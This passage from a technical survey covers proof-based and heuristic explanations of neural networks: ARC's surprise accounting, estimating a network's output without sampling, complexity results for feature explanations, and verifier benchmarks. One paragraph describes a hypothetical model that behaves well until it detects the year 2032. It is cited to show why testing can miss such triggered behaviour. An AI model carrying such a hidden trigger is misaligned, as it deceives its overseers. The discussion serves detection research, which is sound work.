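An explanation leaves out small parts of the computation, and a proof has to allow for the largest error those omissions could cause. Suppose an explanation gets each of 64 activations wrong by 0.001, some too high and some too low, and each neuron in the next layer adds some of these activations and subtracts the others. In the worst case, every error shifts the neuron's result in the same direction, and the result is off by 64 × 0.001 = 0.064. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the result is typically off by √64 × 0.001 = 0.008.

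After three such layers, the worst-case error is 262 and the typical error is about 0.5. A proof that bounds each layer separately has to use 262, which is useless if the margins between logits are around 10. Multiplying out all the weights would show how much the errors cancel, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that computation.

In the Max-of-K networks, the attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Replacing the product with its largest component leaves a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each of the four matrices and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

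### Larger tasks and learned features

In a follow-up, Wilson Wu and others studied networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports their main result, that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. This matches the relationship Gross and colleagues had proposed, but on a different kind of task.

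In both projects, people had to work out a mechanism and write a proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate this with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. A crosscoder describes what the whole network is doing on an input, so a single procedure can in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof.

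The recipe works through the layers in order, and errors accumulate as in the earlier bound for a model with every layer replaced. Part of the new error at each layer comes from treating features as acting separately, which is hard to avoid with ReLU neurons. If one feature adds 3 to the sum inside a neuron and another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs 1, but a proof that uses only the larger contribution gives 3.

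The strongest feature at each neuron made up only about 30% of the total contributions on average in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The resulting bounds were meaningful for single MLP layers but vacuous for the whole model.

Training with a penalty on the weaker contributions raised the figure from 30% to 60% and barely reduced the quality of the reconstructed activations. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, up from 10% without it. This makes the crosscoder easier to reason about, but it has not produced a useful proof for a whole language model.

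### Estimates that assume no hidden connections

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, concluded from it that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour. Ruling these out means proving that there is no hidden pattern, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it.

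ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats parts of a computation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best guess on that basis. For the digits of π, the guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. For the three layers in the earlier example, the guess is an error of about 0.5 instead of 262. The guess can change if someone finds a new pattern.

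Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. If a neuron detects curves and connects strongly to a later one, they assume that no other neuron cancels the signal unless they find one that does. For Max-of-K, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' bounds.

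The approach is attractive for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that occurs only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million random inputs, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take about 10^18.

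This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC proposes searching for such connections thoroughly enough to find every important one.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also needed a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one, since there is no proof to measure. Surprise accounting adds two quantities:

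total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation

Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The explanation's surprise increases each time it relies on something that could have been otherwise. This surprise corresponds to the length of a proof, and the leftover surprise corresponds to a loose bound.

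ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each compute a result from the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
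| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, so 256 "true" outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time. Specifying that the last gate is OR takes one bit, because it could have been AND, and reduces the surprise of each output to log2(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.

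Where signals first enter the gates, exactly one of each matching pair is negated, and after that the NOT gates in the two halves always match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, and the chance of "true" rises only to 78.1%, which barely justifies the extra bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds another seven bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half must be true, so the output is always "true" and no surprise remains. The final explanation is a proof, though the method does not require one.

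ARC decides how low the total should go by comparing it with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Here the designer chose the top half at random, then had to make 23 yes-or-no choices in a particular way to get a circuit that always outputs "true". Those choices amount to 23 bits of selection, so an explanation with 23 bits of surprise is complete.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same accounting to trained networks. The smallest network it works through has ten weights, takes two numbers, and outputs the position of the smaller, with about one error in 13,000. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network's margin is a weighted difference of the two numbers. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which number has the larger coefficient in four of the regions, and about 22 bits for a near-exact balance in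 the other two. The total is about 40 bits, with almost none left over, and ARC thinks this plausibly matches what training had to select.

Networks quickly become harder to understand as they grow. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers. In a network with 432 weights that does the same for ten numbers, the researchers identified what several neurons compute, including the largest number seen so far. But they could not use this to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy as well as random sampling does.

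### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC refocused its research on a more specific goal, beating random sampling at estimating what a network outputs. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, a mechanistic method given a suitable explanation can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the central rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

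The clearest success came in 2026, with a method applied to networks with random weights. Without running the network on any input, the method calculates the average output of each neuron and how the neurons vary together, layer by layer. For instance, if the sum inside a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

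ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method was even better at rare events. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs.

The theorem behind this method, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), holds on average over random weights as the networks become very wide. It does not cover trained networks, where training may have created the kind of connections that the method ignores.

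The method also works less well on deeper networks. ARC and the platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to estimate the average output of random networks, and ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, partly to help methods like ARC's.

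A contestant surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). The survey cites a measurement in which the advantage of ARC's reference method shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. An update in the survey by jamesrahenry (2026) describes a new mechanistic method with 77% less error at 32 layers than a version of ARC's method. Its error was still about eight times that of a method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

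*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes earlier tests on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than more sophisticated methods that only ran the models.

ARC says in an overview of its research that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is feasible.

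### What a proof, an estimate and a sample guarantee

Few methods measure the accuracy of a Max-of-K network better than sampling. A random sample of 10,000 lists, about one in 1,700 of all possible lists, would usually give the accuracy to within 0.06 percentage points. The cubic proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 95.3%.

| | Proof | Heuristic estimate | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
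| Result | A bound that is certain | A best guess | A guess with a known margin of error |
| What it relies on | A correct argument and correct arithmetic | No important connection overlooked | Inputs drawn at random from the right distribution |
| Failures too rare to sample | Ruled out only if the bound is tight enough | Can estimate them without seeing one | Almost always missed |

ARC gives an example in which sampling and mechanistic estimation disagree. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. A sampler estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic method counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its guess of 0 for the rest, so with 2^n possible inputs its estimate is 100/2^n. If the network always outputs 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why the outputs are 1.

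That caution is useful if a network behaves differently when it matters. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests will never reveal the problem unless they simulate that year. A heuristic estimate could in principle reveal it by finding the mechanism that checks the date. But it could also miss that mechanism, and unlike the sampler, it has no general margin of error for a trained network. Only a proof that covers inputs set in 2032 would rule the behaviour out, and nobody can produce such a proof for large networks.

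### Short proofs that nobody can read

One objection to all of these measures is that a short proof may not be understandable. Even the sub-cubic proof for Max-of-K involves about two million arithmetic operations. A person can follow the general argument but has to trust the computer for the rest.

In Max-of-K, short proofs and human understanding went together because people found the mechanism first and wrote the proofs from it. This gives little reason to expect the same if a program searched for the shortest proof on its own, since it might find shortcuts in the weights that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

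ARC accepts that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. It expects an algorithm to read the explanation instead of a person. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it is perhaps not "interpretability". Surprise accounting also doesn't measure how readable an explanation is. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best explanation by this measure may be the list itself.

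Conversely, an account can be correct and easy to understand without leading to a useful proof. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes the Max-of-K networks well, but some proofs based on it gave an accuracy bound near zero because of the small errors it leaves out. Proof length and tightness therefore measure how much of a computation an explanation can replace, which is closer to faithfulness than to plausibility. Someone who only wants assurance that a network is accurate can use the proof without understanding it, but understanding why the network works also requires the description.

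## How hard the explanation problems are in the worst case

Some proved explanations took hours to compute for a single image. Better software could shorten that, but for most of these problems, no program can be fast on every network unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the time to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, which here includes the network. A problem is easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, such as n³ steps for an input of size n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2^n is about 10^30. Harder problems fall into several classes:

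- NP contains yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. "Does this property have a counterexample?" is in NP, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample.
- coNP contains questions where a "no" comes with such evidence, for example "Does every input in the domain give class 1?"
- Σ2p contains questions about whether some choice works against every response, such as "Do any ten features guarantee the prediction, whatever the others do?"
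- #P contains counting problems, such as "How many inputs give class 1?" The related class PP asks only whether more than half of them do.
- NP^PP contains questions about whether some choice works against most responses.

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. A standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes a logical formula true.

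Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared ReLU networks with decision trees and linear classifiers. The table combines their results with others described below. All the results are for features that are 0 or 1.

| Problem | What a correct answer guarantees | Neural network | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
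| Check a feature set | The set fixes the class, whatever the other features do | coNP-complete | Easy | Easy |
| Find a minimal set | The set is sufficient and needs every one of its features | coNP-hard | Easy | Easy |
| Find a smallest set | No sufficient set has fewer features | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete | Easy |
| Find the fewest changes that flip the class | No smaller number of changes flips it | NP-complete | Easy | Easy |
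| Find a smallest set that suffices with a given probability | No smaller set reaches that probability | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Compute exact Shapley values for the class | The scores match their definition | #P-hard | Easy | #P-hard |

### Turning a logical formula into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reported that finding a counterexample to a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so proving the property is coNP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof. For example, one component was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1 but accepted everything in between. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

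Their one-layer construction turns any formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The output y has two parts:

1. For each variable a, add max(0, ½ − a) + max(0, a − ½). This is the distance from a to ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1.
2. For each clause, subtract a penalty that is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The penalty for "a or b" is max(0, 1 − a − b). For "not a or b", replacing a with 1 − a gives max(0, a − b).

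With n variables, y can never exceed n/2. It equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the output is

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, a − b).

At a = 0 and b = 1, y is 1, which equals n/2, so these values satisfy the formula. Adding a third clause, "not b", subtracts another max(0, b) from y. No values make all three clauses true, so y is now below 1 everywhere.

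The same network shows why checking a feature set is hard. Suppose it predicts class 2 when y reaches n/2 and class 1 otherwise. If every input is ½, all the distances are zero, so y is at most 0 and the prediction is class 1. The empty set is sufficient for this prediction exactly when no choice of inputs makes y reach n/2, meaning the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast way to check feature sets would therefore solve satisfiability.

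Conversely, a fast verifier would make checking sufficiency fast, since sufficiency is an invariance property. The two problems are therefore equally hard. Barceló and colleagues prove the result for features that are 0 or 1 by turning the formula's logic gates directly into ReLU neurons.

It is easier to check whether fixed features guarantee a prediction in simpler models. For a decision tree, one can remove the branches that the fixed features rule out and see whether all the remaining leaves give the same class. For a linear classifier, one can set each free feature to its least favourable value and run the model once. This last method doesn't work for a neural network, because the least favourable value of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

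### Minimal and smallest sets

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set with one check per feature. This makes the problem easy for trees and linear classifiers, but each check is hard for a network, as Bassan points out in the talk *Formal XAI*. A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the difficulty altogether, because finding any minimal set for the network built from a formula would show whether the formula is satisfiable. The empty set is the only minimal set if the formula is unsatisfiable, and it is not sufficient otherwise.

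Finding a smallest set is easy for a linear classifier. For example, the lender who approves anyone with a house, or with both a job and a guarantor, could require two points and give two for a house, one for a job and one for a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, fixing features from the largest weight down until approval is certain gives the smallest set, which contains only the house. This works because each feature's weight determines how much freeing it can lower the total, regardless of the other features.

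In a decision tree, a feature's importance depends on which branch the input follows. Checking whether one set of features is enough to determine the output is still easy, but there are exponentially many sets, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient one is NP-complete. For neural networks, checking each set is also hard, which makes the problem Σ2p-complete. A perfect satisfiability solver would let us quickly find minimal sets, from which no feature can be removed, but probably not smallest ones.

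Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Using a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues show that if a further unproven assumption holds and the weights have limited precision, finding the fewest changes that flip the class is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

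Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. Their results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, but don't rank trees against linear models, since smallest sets are easier to find for linear models and counting is easier for trees. The researchers do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and it doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the answers. A computer can quickly find a smallest set for a linear model with a million weights, but the set may have hundreds of thousands of features.

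### Sets that usually suffice

Requiring a set of fixed features to guarantee the class for every value of the free features can force the set to include nearly every feature. A weaker requirement is that the class stays the same with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that this makes the exact problem harder. Deciding whether such a set exists with at most k features is NP^PP-complete for logical circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume NP^PP to be significantly harder than NP or PP.

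In practice, sampling removes part of the difficulty. Checking whether a set's probability reaches δ is hard only because the probability might be extremely close to δ. If δ is 90% and either answer is acceptable for probabilities between 89% and 90%, random sampling will give an acceptable answer with high confidence.

Finding a small set of features remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning every feature already achieves a factor of d, so the best guarantee such a method can give is hardly better.

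Even minimal sets are harder to find, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability. Suppose a lender approves everyone except people with debts and no guarantor, and all four combinations are equally likely. For an applicant who has both debts and a guarantor:

- with nothing fixed, the chance of approval is 75%
- with only the debts fixed, it is 50%
- with only the guarantor fixed, it is 100%

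If δ is 70% and the deletion algorithm tries to free the guarantor first, the probability falls to 50%, so it keeps the guarantor. It then frees the debts and returns the guarantor alone. This result is not minimal, because the empty set also meets the 70% threshold. A second pass would fix this example, but in other cases the set can be reduced only by removing several features together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

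### Explaining the whole model, or only realistic inputs

A set of features can also be sufficient for a whole model, meaning that its values always determine the predicted class. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking this is coNP-hard even for linear classifiers, although checking whether a set is sufficient for one of their predictions is easy.

Suppose a classifier has four yes-or-no features with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and answers "yes" when the weights of the features present add up to at least 14.25. The last feature can change the answer only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 14, as 5 and 9 do. With many large weights, deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

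Bassan and colleagues show that averaging over inputs can make the problem easier. They measure how often two random inputs that agree on the fixed features get the same class. For the lender, two random applicants get the same decision 62.5% of the time. This rises to 75% if the two applicants must agree on whether they have debts. Unlike the probability for a single applicant, this average never falls when more features are fixed, so the deletion algorithm works.

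If the inputs come from a fixed list of examples, the algorithm can compute the average by comparing pairs of examples. It then finds a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding a minimal set for one prediction remains NP-hard for networks even with a fixed list.

A solution to the easier problem gives a weaker guarantee. It describes only average behaviour on the list, so it doesn't explain any particular prediction or cover inputs outside the list. It is closer to a test on a dataset than to a verified invariant.

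Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can make them harder to compute. A sufficient set of pixels normally has to guarantee the model's prediction for every combination of values of the other pixels, including combinations that look like noise. A second model, called a detector, can identify unrealistic images so that the verifier ignores them. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that the explanation problem is then at least as hard as the same problem for the detector.

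Even a decision tree can be hard to explain when the explanation only has to hold for inputs that a detector accepts. A set of features is then sufficient if all accepted inputs that share the original input's values for those features get the same prediction from the tree. A neural network detector can encode a formula and accept only inputs that satisfy it, so checking whether it accepts any input is as hard as satisfiability.

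### Exact Shapley values

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because computing them also solves the problem of counting the inputs that a model assigns to a class. The Shapley values for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output. Suppose the model outputs 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, and has 20 input features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the values for an input in class 1 add up to 0.25, the average output is 0.75, so exactly 786,432 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs are in class 1.

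Barceló and colleagues prove that this kind of counting is #P-complete for networks and linear classifiers, so computing exact Shapley values for the class is #P-hard for both. Amir and colleagues note that polynomial-time methods exist for decision trees.

The difficulty for linear classifiers comes from the threshold that turns a score into a class. When the features are independent, Shapley values for the score itself are easy to compute, because each is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Counting for the class also becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers, but such weights don't make it easy for networks.

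Approximate Shapley values are much easier to compute. A program can draw a random ordering of the features and random values for the absent ones, then record how much the output changes when a feature is added. When the output is 0 or 1, averaging 10,000 such trials estimates that feature's score with a standard error of at most 0.01, regardless of network size. By contrast, even roughly approximating a smallest sufficient set is hard in the worst case.

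### Searching for circuits

Adolfi and colleagues studied circuits made of individual neurons. They distinguished circuits that match the network on known inputs from those that match it on every input.

| Problem | Known inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest circuit that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Find the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
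| Find the fewest neurons to patch to produce a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Easy | Open |

Testing a circuit on known inputs only requires running it, but searching for one is hard because the number of possible circuits doubles with each additional neuron. If the circuit must hold on every possible input, each test is also a verification problem. The same is true of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified over continuous regions, since the verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs for each test.

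A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find on known inputs because it needs only one neuron whose removal is known to break it. If we remove neurons one by one from the full network, the circuit works at first but not at the end, so one of the removals must break it.

Checking whether the output depends on a small group of suspected neurons is also manageable. With 20 neurons, trying every combination takes about a million runs per input. But probably no method can find a smallest circuit in time that grows exponentially only with the network's depth or the circuit's size.

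Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why fast discovery methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. A method that removes one component at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but it cannot find the smallest circuit in every network unless P = NP. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems do not show that it accounts for the failures in any particular language model, where the choice of patching method also matters.

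### Worst-case and typical networks

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Katz and colleagues proved properties of collision-avoidance networks that each had 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on/off patterns. Their program could ignore many of the neurons during the search.

The number of undecided neurons often predicts the difficulty of verification better than the size of the network does. Once every neuron's state is known, linear programming can determine whether the property holds in polynomial time. If bounds fix the states of all but k neurons, at most 2^k such cases remain to be checked. Enlarging the input domain usually leaves more neurons undecided, so the same network can be easy to verify at a small radius and impractical to verify at a larger one.

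According to Bassan, verifiers could handle networks of fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about ten million by 2023–2025, though they still could not handle state-of-the-art models. The problem is NP-complete, so its worst-case difficulty did not change over that period. This is good evidence that worst-case results poorly predict what a verifier can do on a given network, although the largest networks may also have been tested on easier properties.

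It is less clear what makes a trained network easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for quantities that better describe the difficulty in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests they do not.

The theorems also apply only to methods that must always reach the exact answer. An incomplete verifier can return a larger sufficient set, and returning every feature takes no computation. The hard part is proving that a much smaller set is sufficient, or that every feature in it is necessary.

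Comparing the running times of formal and informal methods can therefore be misleading. SHAP is fast partly because it estimates scores that are #P-hard to compute exactly, and circuit discovery is fast partly because it doesn't search for the best circuit. A verifier that takes hours to find a minimal sufficient set is solving its problem exactly. It would be fairer to compare SHAP with a verifier that stops early and returns a larger set, though only the verifier would prove something about the prediction.

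## Ways to reach larger networks

Worst-case hardness does not rule out methods that work on particular networks or give less than an exact answer. Researchers have tried shrinking the network, accepting a small risk of error, changing how networks are built, and proving properties of only one part of a model.

### How far verifiers have got

The annual verification competition gives the best overall picture. It had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 24 regular and six extended benchmarks in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

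| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
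| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves few neurons undecided, while others let all 150,528 input values vary.

Transformers are harder to verify partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the product of x and 1 − x is at most 0.25, but a verifier that uses only the separate range of each factor must allow for a product as high as 1. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had also removed properties that a basic method could prove, so the remaining tasks were difficult.

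Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. That result is hard to assess because the benchmark contains few if any false properties that would expose an unsound tool, and ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

Most of the tasks concern small changes to an input, but some involve checking whether a controller keeps a system stable or whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The 2026 competition also introduced a format in which one property can refer to several networks, which is needed to compare a circuit with its network.

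The verified networks that handle language are mainly the sentence classifiers. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list. The proofs therefore do not cover the language model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The proofs are meant to show that the predicted next token stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of a prompt's activations. Precise bounds for all 50,257 possible tokens would take too much computation, so the method computes them for a shortlist of competing tokens and uses a looser bound for the rest.

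In one setting, its results matched those of a search for counterexamples on 25 of 50 samples. It failed to prove the other 25, although the search found no counterexamples for them. Those samples passed the shortlist check and failed only on the looser bound. Ladner and Althoff certified one layer at a time because verifiers could not yet propagate their paraphrase boxes through the full model.

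### Verifying a smaller network first

FaVeX and FAME speed up the search for sufficient feature sets with better queries and bounds that take less computation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) instead run the queries on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave similarly and replacing their exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the difference.

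Their introductory example has three features between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons. The input is (0, 1, 1), and the network predicts class 2. When features 2 and 3 are fixed, the first two hidden neurons range from 3 to 5 and the third from 6 to 7. The neurons' weights for class 1 are 2, 1 and 1, so that class's score lies between 15 and 22. Merging all three gives one neuron with a range of 3 to 7 and a weight of 4, which widens the score's range to between 12 and 28.

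| Fixed features | Merged neurons | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Proved |
| 3 | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Two of the three | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Proved |

Feature 3 alone is sufficient, but the verifier can prove this only after splitting one neuron off from the merged group. The full procedure does this for each feature in turn:

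1. Merge neurons and ask the verifier whether the prediction still holds when this feature varies along with those already freed.
2. If the proof succeeds, free the feature. The proof also applies to the original network, because the merged network's ranges always contain the original's outputs.
3. If it fails, run the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, keep the feature in the explanation.
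4. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so split some of the merged neurons and try again.

If necessary, the splitting continues until it restores the original network. Given enough time, it leads to the same minimal set that the deletion algorithm finds. Stopping early still gives a sufficient set, but it may not be minimal.

The average time per explanation fell 41% on MNIST (from 208 seconds to 122), 36% on CIFAR-10 (from 1,838 to 1,181) and 56% on GTSRB (from 23,504 to 10,235). With a 100-second limit on MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

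Adjusting the amount of merging for each query accounts for part of the improvement. When Bassan and colleagues fixed the size of the merged MNIST network in advance, explanations found within the same time limit averaged 507 pixels when the network had a tenth of the original neurons, 286 when it had half and 373 when it had nine tenths. A very small network gives loose ranges, and a large one is slow to verify.

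A reduction of about half is useful, but it does not make a much larger class of networks feasible to verify. The method still depends on an ordinary verifier, and the hardest queries may need most of the original neurons.

### Guarantees for most inputs

Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can also use conformal prediction, which only requires running the network. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

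In its simplest form, the method draws n random inputs from a region and records the lowest margin among them. If another input comes from the same distribution, the chance that its margin is at least that high is

n / (n + 1) or more.

With 100 inputs, this probability is about 99%, whatever the size of the network. It is taken over the draws of both the 100 inputs and the new one.

The small network shows how this differs from an invariant. Within 0.5 of (0.6, −0.4) in each feature, class 1 wins everywhere except in a corner that makes up about 0.4% of the region. A hundred random inputs would all miss that corner 68% of the time. The user would then report that a random input has about a 99% probability of a positive margin, which is correct. But the invariant "class 1 wins throughout the region" is false, and anyone looking for a failure could choose an input from the corner.

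Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for every input within a certain distance, with a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong. For a heat map, it can certify individual pixels:

1. Add random noise to the image many times and compute an attribution map for each noisy copy.
2. For each pixel, count how often it is among the highest-scoring 10%, say.
3. Use the count to find a probability p that the pixel's true rate almost certainly exceeds.

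If p is above one half, a majority of noisy maps will include the pixel for every image within a Euclidean distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from the original. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.32. A 784-pixel image reaches that distance if every pixel changes by about 0.011, or if one pixel changes by 0.32.

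This method works on large networks because it treats them as black boxes, but it certifies only the majority vote over noisy maps, and the original map may be less stable.

The certificate is also evidence only that an explanation is stable under small changes to the image, and its faithfulness to the network needs separate evidence. An edge detector produces similar pictures for similar images, so many pixels of its output could be certified even though it doesn't use the network. Many pixels could also be certified for guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little when the randomization test replaced the network's weights with random values.

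### Networks built to be explained

Bassan and colleagues list self-explaining networks as one way to avoid the computation needed to search for an explanation. Such a network can output a set of features along with its prediction. Training rewards it for choosing few features and for keeping the same prediction when the other features change.

Training alone does not prove that a set learned this way is sufficient. A verifier could check it with a single query, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one per pixel. A successful check would prove sufficiency but not minimality. The query could also time out on a large network, which would leave only the evidence from training.

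Additive models go further by restricting what the model can compute. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Suppose class 1 wins when the total is positive, and three features have these contributions:

| Feature | Present contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Loss if freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
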